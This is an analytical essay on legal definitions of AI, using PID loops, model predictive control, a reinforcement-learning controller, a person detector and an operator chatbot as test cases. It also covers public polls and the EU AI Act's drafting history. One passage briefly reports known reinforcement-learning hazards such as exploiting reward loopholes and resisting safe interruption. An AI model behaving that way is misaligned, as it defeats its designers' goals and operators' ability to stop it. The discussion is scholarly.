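# Chatbots, Industrial Controllers and the Legal Definition of AI

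## Chatbots, industrial controllers and how a law can define AI

Most statutes about artificial intelligence apply only to software that meets their definition of an "AI system". The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses this term, as do laws in several US states. Legislators have mostly defined it broadly. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, published one of the most influential definitions. It describes a machine-based system that, for objectives that humans define, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

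A chatbot such as ChatGPT fits that description. Read literally, the description also covers the device that holds a tank at 80 degrees. A human sets the target, the device works out how far to open a steam valve, and a real tank gets warmer. Engineers have built such devices for about a century, and few of them would call the devices AI.

Much of the public now associates the word "AI" with chatbots. This raises the questions of whether that association shaped these definitions and whether the duties attached to them make sense in a factory. The OECD wording is three years older than ChatGPT, so the answer to the first question can't be a simple yes. The answer to the second depends a lot on the industrial system, because industrial systems differ from each other about as much as they differ from chatbots.

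### Five test systems

The simplest is the PID loop. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were of this kind. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds up:

u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The error e is the gap between the value the operator wants (the setpoint) and the value the sensor reports. The output u is the command to the valve, and the gains Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer picks. Suppose the setpoint is 80°C and the sensor reports 76.2°C, up from 76.0°C a second ago. The error is 3.8 degrees and is shrinking by 0.2 degrees a second. Suppose past errors add up to 153.8 degree-seconds, and Kp, Ki and Kd are 2, 0.1 and 5. The proportional term is 2 × 3.8 = 7.6, the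 integral term is 0.1 × 153.8 = 15.38, and the derivative term is 5 × (−0.2) = −1. The total is 21.98, so the valve opens to about 22%. The controller repeats the calculation a second later.

PID loops fail in ways that engineers know well. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, proportional action with a gain of 1 leaves half of the requested change undone. A gain of 5 cuts the shortfall to 17%, but at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. The integral term removes the shortfall, but Calerga's software tutorial *PID Windup* explains that once a valve is fully open, the feedback loop is in effect broken and the integral keeps growing. With the gains above, a four-degree error that lasts ten minutes adds 240 percentage points to the command, and the valve then stays wide open well after the tank has passed 80 degrees. The derivative term amplifies sensor noise.

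A model predictive controller usually sits one level up and gives the PID loops their setpoints. It uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of possible moves, finds the sequence with the lowest cost, applies the first move and starts over. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications by 1999, most of the classified ones in oil refining. For most commercial products the cost is roughly

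J = Σ Q(y − r)² + Σ T s² + Σ R(u − uₛ)² + Σ S(Δu)²

The terms penalise, in order, predicted outputs y that stray from their desired path r, breaches s of operating limits, inputs u that stray from their preferred resting values uₛ, and abrupt moves Δu. The weights Q, T, R and S set how much each term counts. A simple example uses only the first and last terms, looks one step ahead, and sets Q = 1 and S = 0.25. Suppose the model predicts that each extra point of valve opening warms the tank by half a degree. From 76 degrees, the total penalty for a move of Δu is (4 − 0.5Δu)² + 0.25(Δu)². The penalty is 16 for doing nothing and also 16 for closing the whole gap at once with a move of 8 points. A move of 4 points has the lowest penalty, 8, and takes the tank to a predicted 78 degrees.

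Vendors mostly get that figure of half a degree per point by regression, which is where a routine engineering tool starts to look like machine learning. Plant staff step each input up and down 8 to 15 times, in a test that can take 5 to 15 days. Software then picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's output and the measured output. Some of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey add a neural network to the model.

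A model built from test data is a poor guide outside the range of those data, and plants change. If a modification triples the tank's true response, the same 4-point move overshoots the target by two degrees. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, lists changes in feedstock and worn equipment as common causes of declining controller performance, and cites a Japanese survey in which a third of users called dealing with such decline a major problem. An operator who doesn't understand a move may also switch the controller off, sometimes for the rest of the shift.

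A learned controller uses a neural network or similar function to turn sensor readings into valve settings. Engineers don't write the control law themselves. Instead, a training program adjusts the function until its actions score well. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that the engineers design. The best-documented case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. In March 2023, the control-equipment supplier Yokogawa announced jointly with ENEOS Materials that the plant would formally adopt such a controller, and called this the first adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant (Yokogawa, 2023).

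The column purifies butadiene. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, because neither PID nor the existing advanced control could do this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the new controller was introduced. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the controller there, and retrained it when its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. It has now been in use for more than four years, and the column uses about 40% less steam than it did under manual control. All these figures come from the supplier and its customer.

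Such a controller could go wrong in ways already known from reinforcement learning. The legal scholar Schuett lists these hazards in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (first posted in 2019 under another title and revised after the EU's 2021 draft law): damage to things that the reward left out, exploitation of loopholes in the reward, and trouble interrupting the system safely. ENEOS reports none of these problems, and it did not rely on the training to prevent them. Rule-based limits constrained the controller, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic trips) stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

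The fourth system is a person-detection stop, which halts a machine when somebody comes within reach. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes one from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. A neural network classifies sensor images of the floor around a robot arm as showing a person or no person. The arm stops if the network detects a person, but it must not stop for the automated carts that cross the same floor. Engineers use machine learning here because nobody can write an exact rule for what a human looks like. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this also makes the system hard to test. There is no exact specification to test against, so the training images have to serve as one.

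The dangerous failure is missing a person, because the detector gives no warning when it does so. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports that a common detector, YOLOv8, found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of general photographs. These were not factory scenes, so the figure doesn't estimate how a safety product would perform on a shop floor, but it does show that an ordinary detector is far from reliable enough to trust next to a robot arm. Adding a second network that rejected doubtful images raised the share to 84.5% among the images it accepted. On unfamiliar material, such as sketches, paintings and bad weather, the average was only 34.2%.

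Certified products still exist. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a camera sensor certified to SIL 1, the lowest of four levels in the main functional-safety standard, and described it as the first of its kind in the world. An article in DGUV Forum, a magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that testing and certifying AI in machine protection is complex and requires new methods.

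The last system is a chatbot that advises plant operators. Its language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. An operator might ask why the column's level is drifting, and the chatbot might suggest a likely cause and a valve to adjust. The typical failure is a wrong answer that reads like a right one, such as a correct procedure with a valve number from a different unit. The chatbot doesn't control any equipment, so its advice can cause harm only if someone acts on it.

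### How far the plant systems differ from a chatbot

The plant systems have narrow inputs. A PID loop takes in one error signal, and the largest model predictive controllers handle several hundred variables. A detector takes in far more, about 410,000 pixels per image at the resolution Zimmermann and colleagues used, but in a plant its images always show the same floor. The chatbot accepts anything an operator can type, including questions its testers never thought of.

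They also act faster than people can supervise. In the control hierarchy that Qin and Badgwell describe, PID loops act every second and predictive controllers every minute, and Invanta gives its sensor's reaction time in milliseconds. Protection therefore has to be in place beforehand, as limits and interlocks. The chatbot's advice has no effect until somebody reads it, which gives that person a chance to catch mistakes, though perhaps not much of one once operators trust the machine. Forbes and colleagues warn that some operators yield all responsibility to a predictive controller.

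Factory systems differ in how thoroughly they can be tested. An engineer with a decent model of the process can calculate the gain at which a PID loop becomes unstable. Engineers test predictive controllers with simulations, but Qin and Badgwell concede that even the most thorough ones usually miss some scenarios. For a person detector, engineers can only measure error rates on sample images, just as they can only check a chatbot's results on sample questions. In this respect the detector is more like the chatbot than the PID loop, even though the detector and the loop may run in the same factory.

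Plant systems mostly endanger the people near the machine, who are usually trained staff already protected by occupational-safety rules. A public chatbot can reach anyone with a phone. The operator chatbot falls in between because its user is a trained employee, but its bad advice can affect the same distillation column that a learned controller runs.

### Four ways to define AI

A legislator can define AI by its likeness to humans, by listing techniques, by function, or by capability. Schuett proposes six requirements for any such definition, drawn from EU and US legal principles and from good drafting practice. The definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change.

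Definitions by human likeness are the oldest of the four approaches and the most weighted towards chatbots. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of a US Department of Defense strategy that refers to "tasks that normally require human intelligence". He sees an advantage in this style because it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Schuett objects that nobody agrees on what human intelligence is, so nobody can say precisely where the definition stops. The PID loop illustrates the problem. Nicolas Minorsky worked out its theory in 1922 after observing how a helmsman steered a ship. The loop took over a skilled human task, but it stopped seeming intelligent once it was everywhere. John McCarthy, who helped to coin the term AI, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

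A list of techniques is much more precise, since developers know which methods they used. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, included one in an annex. But the technique a system uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning can play board games or run distillation columns. Schuett also doubts that today's techniques will still be the relevant ones later. Whether the law covers model predictive control depends on how long the list is. A list that names only neural networks would exclude most of these controllers, but one that extends to statistical methods could include those whose plant model is fitted by least squares.

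Definitions by function look at what a system produces or what it is for. The OECD's definition is of this type, although O'Shaughnessy calls it "capability-based", because it concerns the kind of output and sets no level of ability. This approach most easily covers the PID loop, and the problem of covering too much has come up in practice. In 2017 New York City created a task force on "automated decision systems", and a city agency argued that the definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. O'Shaughnessy writes that by the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining the systems that should be subject to oversight. A functional list can also be too short. The OECD's "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" arguably left out systems that generate text and images, and the EU draft added "content". A narrower version defines systems by a specific use,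 such as facial recognition, and Schuett rates definitions of this kind best at not covering too much.

Capability can mean what a system can do, or a proxy for its general power, such as the computation used to train it. The two meanings give nearly opposite results. One of Schuett's sample capabilities is physical interaction, which means using sensors to perceive surroundings and effectors to change them. That covers a PID loop on a valve but not a chatbot that only gives advice. A high threshold for training computation does the reverse. A PID loop has three parameters and no training run, while O'Shaughnessy notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has billions of parameters and needed millions of dollars' worth of computation.

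The table applies a plain reading of each approach to the five systems. A court might read some of them differently.

| Definition by | PID loop | Predictive controller | Learned controller | Person-detection stop | Operator chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, it replaced operators' judgement | Yes, perception | Yes |
| Technique (machine learning) | No | Depends on whether regression counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
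| Function (OECD, 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability: physical interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability: high training computation | No | No | No | No | Yes, through its language model |

### Scope and tier

A law's definition of AI determines whom it covers, but legislators decide separately what those people must do, usually by sorting systems into tiers with different duties. According to O'Shaughnessy, the drafters of the EU AI Act took a set of tools, from voluntary codes of conduct to outright bans, and assigned them to applications by level of risk. Under such a scheme, a PID loop could meet the definition of an AI system and its maker could still have no duties. Schuett thought the 2021 draft took this approach so far that the term AI was an "empty shell", and that the lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined how the law applied.

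If a law defines AI too narrowly, no tier can make up for the error, because the law doesn't cover the excluded systems at all. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the algorithm that British regulators used to produce school grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Senior officials resigned after the row over its results. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a law that covered only modern machine learning would have missed it. He concludes that regulators should start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is specific to complex systems.

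Schuett draws nearly the opposite lesson. He would drop the word AI from the scope of the law and name particular techniques, uses and capabilities, preferably in combination. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and people must be able to tell whether a rule binds them. Coverage creates work even in the lowest tier, since a company with thousands of control loops still has to establish that they belong there. The amount of work depends on how clear the tiers are. A broad definition does little harm if a manufacturer can classify a PID loop in a minute, but it is a burden in itself if classification takes a lawyer and a control engineer a week, regardless of the duties that follow.

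A manufacturer who complains that the law treats its valve controller like a chatbot could mean that the controller should not count as AI, or that it counts but carries the wrong duties. Legislators would have to change the definition to address the first complaint, but they could address the second by moving the controller to another tier.

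## What the public and policymakers take AI to be

A legislator who pictures AI as a chatbot could define AI wrongly, put systems in the wrong tier, or make neither mistake. The first question is whether people do picture AI that way, and pollsters have asked them.

For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer, at 29%, was chatbots in general or a particular brand, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Most people therefore gave an answer other than chatbots, or none at all. Adding the answers about images, videos, generative AI and language models brings the total to only 42%.

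Pew Research Center (2026) published the full results separately, with twenty named categories, none of them industrial. Driverless cars, perhaps the closest to a machine controller, accounted for less than 0.5%. A few people may have named factory systems in the 16% of answers that Pew filed under "other".

One question in the survey was about thermostats, which are similar to the device that holds a tank at 80 degrees. Pew told thermostat owners that some models use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns, and asked whether theirs did. Only 13% said yes. But Pew's wording had already tied AI to learning, so we can't tell from the answers where people would have drawn the line themselves.

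### Why the polls don't show a trend

An earlier poll seems to give a different result. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), 1,000 US citizens picked from ten options the type of AI that came to mind first. Robotic automation systems led with 20%, ahead of text generation tools (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%). The 2023 and 2026 questions are too different to show whether chatbots overtook robots between those years.

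Pew let people answer freely and then sorted the answers, while YouGov made them choose from a list. The list had one obvious option for robots, but someone thinking of ChatGPT could pick text generation, support chatbots or perhaps virtual personal assistants (9%), which together add up to 32%. YouGov had also asked the same people to describe AI in their own words, and reports, without percentages, that chatbots, robots and virtual assistants came up most. So chatbots may have been near the top in 2023 as well. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used a shorter list with one option for chatbots, which got 19% against 21% for robots, a gap well inside the poll's margin of error.

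People also recognise uses of AI that they don't think of first. In the 2024 poll, 40% said that AI had had a positive effect on manufacturing, which tied with health care for the highest share among ten sectors, and only 18% weren't sure. The public evidently doesn't find AI in factories strange, even though it isn't what comes to mind. Recognition also depends on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 68% of Americans correctly picked fitness trackers as the product that uses AI when the alternatives were things like thermometers. Only 46% called a fitness tracker AI when YouGov asked later that year whether each of ten technologies was an example.

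In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans in each of twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted the 11,790 valid answers into twenty groups. The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). None of the groups is about running a machine or a plant. About 27% of the answers compared AI to a search engine, assistant, library, teacher or friend, all of which people can ask questions.

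Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". By this measure, human-like descriptions became 34% more common over the period. Comparisons with teachers and friends grew, while comparisons with computers and search engines declined. The series starts half a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it doesn't cover earlier descriptions of AI.

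In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the release of ChatGPT established conversation as the default form of AI in the public imagination, after decades in which AI was mostly built into specialised tools. They use this claim as a premise of their critique of chatbots and don't measure it. Pew's 29% only partly supports it, since chatbots are the most common association but far from the only one. Even their contrasting examples of specialised AI are research tools, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and FourCastNet for weather, rather than controllers.

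### A human-like picture older than ChatGPT

The most useful comparison of how policymakers and researchers define AI dates from before chatbots became popular. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-profit groups. They sorted the definitions using a scheme from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. "Human" definitions compare the machine with how people think or behave, while "ideal" definitions depend on whether it reasons correctly or achieves the goal it was given, even if its methods are unlike a person's.

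Researchers leaned towards the ideal type. In a first survey of 98 researchers, only 18 wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions were ideal. Because that sample was small, Krafft and colleagues ran a second survey, in which 86 researchers chose among four ready-made definitions and 65% preferred an ideal one. Policy documents leaned towards the human type, which made up 57% of their definitions. A cruder check found a similar difference, with the word "human" appearing in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

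These documents are only a proxy for policymakers' views, because Microsoft and OpenAI wrote some of them and none of the percentages describes statutes. Still, they suggest that ChatGPT did not prompt every law that compares machines with people. The US defence act for fiscal year 2019 already referred to systems designed to think or act like a human. The public had a similar view of AI. Krafft and colleagues cite a 2019 British survey in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI equated it with robots.

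The older and newer pictures are also hard to tell apart, because a chatbot is the most human-like AI product most people have used. If a law from 2024 refers to human-like reasoning, its drafter could have been thinking of ChatGPT, the Terminator or a definition from 2018.

Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions of AI would make regulators overlook ordinary systems already in use. In their first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are based on AI, but earlier research on city technology policy had found that government employees did not see them that way. Researchers were less sure about simple machines, and only 60% counted the Roomba robot vacuum. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition because it describes what a system does and therefore includes existing technology.

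Read literally, that same definition covers a PID loop. So the breadth that troubles manufacturers may come partly from attempts to correct the popular picture of AI. Krafft and colleagues endorsed the definition after the OECD had published it, so their endorsement isn't evidence of what the OECD's drafters intended. But it shows that someone who wanted a definition that wasn't centred on humanoid robots had a good reason to choose wording that also covers valve controllers.

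### What changed among legislators

Legislators were talking about AI well before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the US Congress and the UK Parliament were still rising in 2020. The increase after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was much steeper. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma et al., 2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly, and found a surge in all four after the release, mostly over ethics and regulation. Debates emphasised defence in the United States, innovation and workforce development in Singapore, and ethical governance in the EU.

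Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024. According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises their study, the underlying narratives stayed largely the same throughout, and ChatGPT had little effect on them. Members already believed that politics could govern AI and that Europe should coordinate its rules. This is consistent with the surge Suter and colleagues found if ChatGPT greatly increased discussion of AI without changing its content. It is evidence against the idea that chatbots made European legislators rethink what AI was, but it isn't conclusive, since a few people can rewrite a definition while the speeches stay the same.

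The United States has a direct before-and-after comparison, but only for local politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Over half (52%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events in that year might explain part of the change. They also report that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and that state legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Many of the state laws that passed covered specific uses, such as deepfakes in political advertising or AI in law enforcement.

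These studies measure attention, attitudes and themes, but not whether ChatGPT changed the wording of a statute. No published study seems to measure that.

### Three routes from a picture to a law

Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell about AI, including their beliefs about what it is, drive the law. The claim is hard to test in that general form because nearly any statute fits some story. It becomes easier to test if we specify how someone's idea of AI would end up in a legal text. There are at least three plausible ways this could happen, and each would leave different evidence.

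People who draft a definition test it on cases they know. Drafters who mainly know chatbots will notice if the wording leaves out generated text, but may not notice if it covers a steam valve. There is some evidence that legislators notice the omission. Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (Reuters, April 2023) reported that the EU's 108-page draft from 2021 used the word "chatbot" once, and that members of the European Parliament were rushing to update it. Legislators have since become users themselves. In August 2026, The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* described committee chairs' alarm that members and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. This came too late to influence the original AI Act, but it could influence later legislation.

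Legislators may understand industrial AI well and still write a law about chatbots because voters are worried about chatbots. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how such worries can reinforce themselves, in what they called an availability cascade. People judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example. News coverage makes the example easier to recall, and people who know little about the subject take other people's concern as evidence. Some join in because they don't want to look indifferent. This produces more coverage, and eventually politicians have to respond. Kuran and Sunstein argued that alarm about Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, went beyond what the evidence justified and helped bring about federal clean-up legislation.

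Public attention to AI shows the beginnings of a cascade. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that articles about AI in the outlets it studied rose from 132 a month in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 a month afterward. At most of these outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a "focusing event", a sudden event that concentrates public attention, because debates about AI had been abstract until anyone could type a prompt and get an answer.

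It is less clear that the public set the agenda. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They found, in preliminary results, that academics led the debate while politicians were fairly quiet. If experts set the agenda elsewhere too, people drafting laws may get their picture of AI from researchers, who tend to prefer definitions based on function, according to Krafft and colleagues.

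Public pressure could also bring factories under an AI law without changing the definition of AI. A legislator who needs a bill quickly will probably copy an existing definition. If a panic about chatbots prompted the bill, the legislator could copy the OECD's 2019 wording, which would cover factories too. So although the OECD definition predates ChatGPT, public concern about chatbots could still be the reason factories are regulated.

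**Courts.** Judges commonly give a word its ordinary meaning if the statute doesn't define it. A statutory definition of "AI system" normally takes precedence, but it may contain everyday words, such as "infer" or "autonomy", that a judge has to interpret. What people ordinarily mean by AI is closer to ChatGPT than to a PID loop. Unlike the other two routes, this one would help manufacturers, because a judge who adopted that meaning would exclude conventional controllers from the law. The city employees who didn't class licence plate readers as AI are a small example of how an ordinary understanding can narrow a rule in practice.

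The table lists what one would expect to find if each route had operated, and what one would expect if chatbots had made no difference.

| Route | Drafting dates | Wording | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' own examples | Definition written or revised after November 2022 | Terms that suit chatbots, such as "content" or "prompt" | General duties that assume a user who reads or converses |
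| Public pressure | Bill introduced after November 2022, perhaps with an older definition | A borrowed definition, with separate clauses for products in the news | Duties aimed at publicised harms, such as deception or fake images |
| Courts | No effect on drafting; rulings change after 2022 | Text stays the same, but judges read it more narrowly | Same duties for fewer systems |
| No influence from chatbots | Definition settled before November 2022 and then left alone | Engineering terms such as "input", "output" and "environment" | Duties taken from product-safety or anti-discrimination law |

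The duties a law imposes are better evidence than its date of whether the popular picture of AI distorted the law on industrial AI. Distortion would show up as a duty that applies to an industrial controller, such as one running a distillation column, but only makes sense for a system that talks to people. Legislators had good reasons to write rules for chatbots after 2022, because hundreds of millions of people had started using them. A rule that a chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine shows only that legislators had noticed this change, and it places no burden on the column's operator.

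## How the EU definition was drafted before and after ChatGPT

Dated drafts of the EU AI Act exist from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so some of these predictions can be checked. An EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then each adopt their own version, and negotiators settle the differences in meetings called trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the EU published the final law in July 2024, nineteen months after it.

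The table compares the definition of an AI system at each stage. It includes the OECD's revised definition of November 2023 because the final EU wording follows it closely.

| Clause | Commission, April 2021 | Council, November 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | Final Act, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing relative to ChatGPT | 19 months before | 12 days before | 6 months after | 11 months after | 19 months after |
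| Kind of thing | "software" | "a system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Techniques | Three-part list in an annex | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based | None | None | None in the article itself |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varies between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adapting after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible but not required |
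| Objectives | "human-defined" | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Infers how to achieve objectives | Not mentioned | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, with content marked as generative AI | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

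### The 2021 list of techniques

Under the Commission's definition, software counted as AI if its developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I and it could produce outputs that influence its surroundings, for objectives that humans define. The annex listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written down; and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Commission could have updated the list without going through the full legislative process.

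The last entry, which covered statistical approaches, caused most of the problems. Patrick Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, gave evidence to German and French parliamentary committees two weeks after the proposal came out. His *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) argued that the definition covered almost all existing and future software. His example was a program that computes the mean of some numbers, which would count as AI because a mean is a statistical procedure.

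This skips the second half of the definition, but that half doesn't exclude much. If a shop uses last week's average sales to decide how much to order, the average is arguably a prediction that influences the world. The annex's title, which referred to *artificial intelligence* techniques, doesn't exclude an ordinary average either. Portugal's government pointed out that the law defined AI as whatever used the listed techniques, so a reader trying to work out which techniques counted as AI had to go back to the list. Portugal called the result "absurdly vague".

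The standard reply to Glauner is that a broad definition does little harm if most of the systems it covers are subject to few duties. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the proposal as combining a broad definition with defined categories and use cases. According to Wörsdörfer's *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), systems outside the high-risk category were still subject to general product-safety law and, in some cases, a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

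The Dutch government saw a weakness in this reply. It worried that the definition, the list of techniques and the high-risk uses were all so broad that together they could cover algorithms that posed hardly any risk. The high-risk uses included safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The reply is therefore less convincing for simple software that protects a gas network than for an equally simple control loop that keeps a vat of paint warm.

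The Council briefly made this problem worse for industry. Its first redraft, in November 2021, added systems that "control emissions and pollution" to the high-risk list, a fair description of many plant controllers. The Council's draft no longer included this entry a year later.

### What governments asked for in 2021

In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, governments sent the Council written comments on the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects comments from seventeen of them. At least ten of the seventeen wanted a narrower or more precise definition, and the number may be higher because the Council removed some comments from the public copy.

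Austria complained that the definition would classify almost any modern code as AI. Estonia objected that it covered much that people consider "just IT", and wanted to limit it to the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning. Slovakia asked for a real example of an AI system that used only the techniques in the third entry, and doubted that one existed. Poland wanted to remove statistical techniques. Czechia wanted to exclude simple regression models and "simple" information systems whose fixed algorithms come from humans.

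Denmark wanted the definition to require a level of autonomy, and it wanted a recital to exclude software that merely automates codified rules. Both requests reappear in later drafts. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create obligations of their own. Spain also asked for an autonomy requirement, and it wanted "machine-based system" to replace "software" so that the law could cover future AI built in hardware.

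Several governments argued from what people normally call AI. Denmark objected that the proposal covered common, decades-old statistical systems. Belgium pointed out that few people would see randomised medical trials as AI, although they use statistics. The officials' idea of AI, rather than the public's, influenced the drafting and pushed towards a narrower law. Chatbots had no visible part in that idea, which also resembles the habit McCarthy complained about, of no longer calling a technique AI once it works.

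The governments' examples came from police work, hospitals and immigration offices. None of the published comments on the definition gives a factory as an example of the law reaching too far. The debate was mostly about governments' own software, but manufacturers benefited from it too.

### The Council's redrafts

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, produced the first redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It is dated 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release. It kept the annex but added what has turned out to be the most important condition, that an AI system "infers how to achieve" the goals people set for it through learning, reasoning or modelling.

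The presidency said it wanted to keep out traditional software that people don't normally consider AI. The idea is that ordinary software follows a method somebody has written down, while AI works out at least part of its method. A PID loop gets a tank to 80 degrees using an engineer's formula, whereas the controller at ENEOS got its method from training.

The word "infers" probably came from the OECD. The Slovenian draft also contains the phrase "machine and/or human-based data and inputs", which appears word for word in a longer version of the OECD's 2019 definition. That version includes the phrase "model inference", and Portugal had sent it to the Council as a possible template a month before the Slovenian draft.

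The same draft identified "content" as the output of "generative AI systems", with text, video and images as examples, a year before ChatGPT made the term "generative AI" familiar. The Commission had already included "content" in the list of outputs in April 2021.

France and then Czechia took over the presidency and continued the work. The member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the wording of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. They sent it to ministers in a document dated 25 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). People usually date the position to December, when ministers adopted it, which makes it look as if it was written after ChatGPT's release.

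This version deleted the annex and required an AI system to use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The stated purpose was to separate AI from more classical software. A recital excluded any system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which is close to what Denmark had requested. Another recital stated that most AI systems would have no specific duties attached to them under the Act, although authorities could still step in if one proved dangerous.

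The definition narrowed less than it appeared to. Statistical techniques and optimisation were no longer in an annex, but the Council listed both in a recital as examples of machine learning. Even so, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council's decisions on the definition on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, though it remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the Act.

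### Parliament, the OECD and the final text

The Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, was the first definition that legislators settled after ChatGPT's release, and it doesn't look like an attempt to capture chatbots. It had no list of techniques and did not use the word "infers". It also left "content" out of the listed outputs, and the Parliament explained in a recital that content counts as a form of prediction. Most of the wording came from the OECD, because the Parliament said it wanted to stay close to the work of international organisations. The trilogues were under way by September, when Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three institutions' texts side by side.

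The OECD was revising its own definition at the same time. The version of 8 November 2023 replaced the "human-defined" objectives of 2019 with "explicit or implicit" ones, added "content" to the outputs, and required a system to infer from its input how to generate those outputs. In a second sentence, the OECD noted that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

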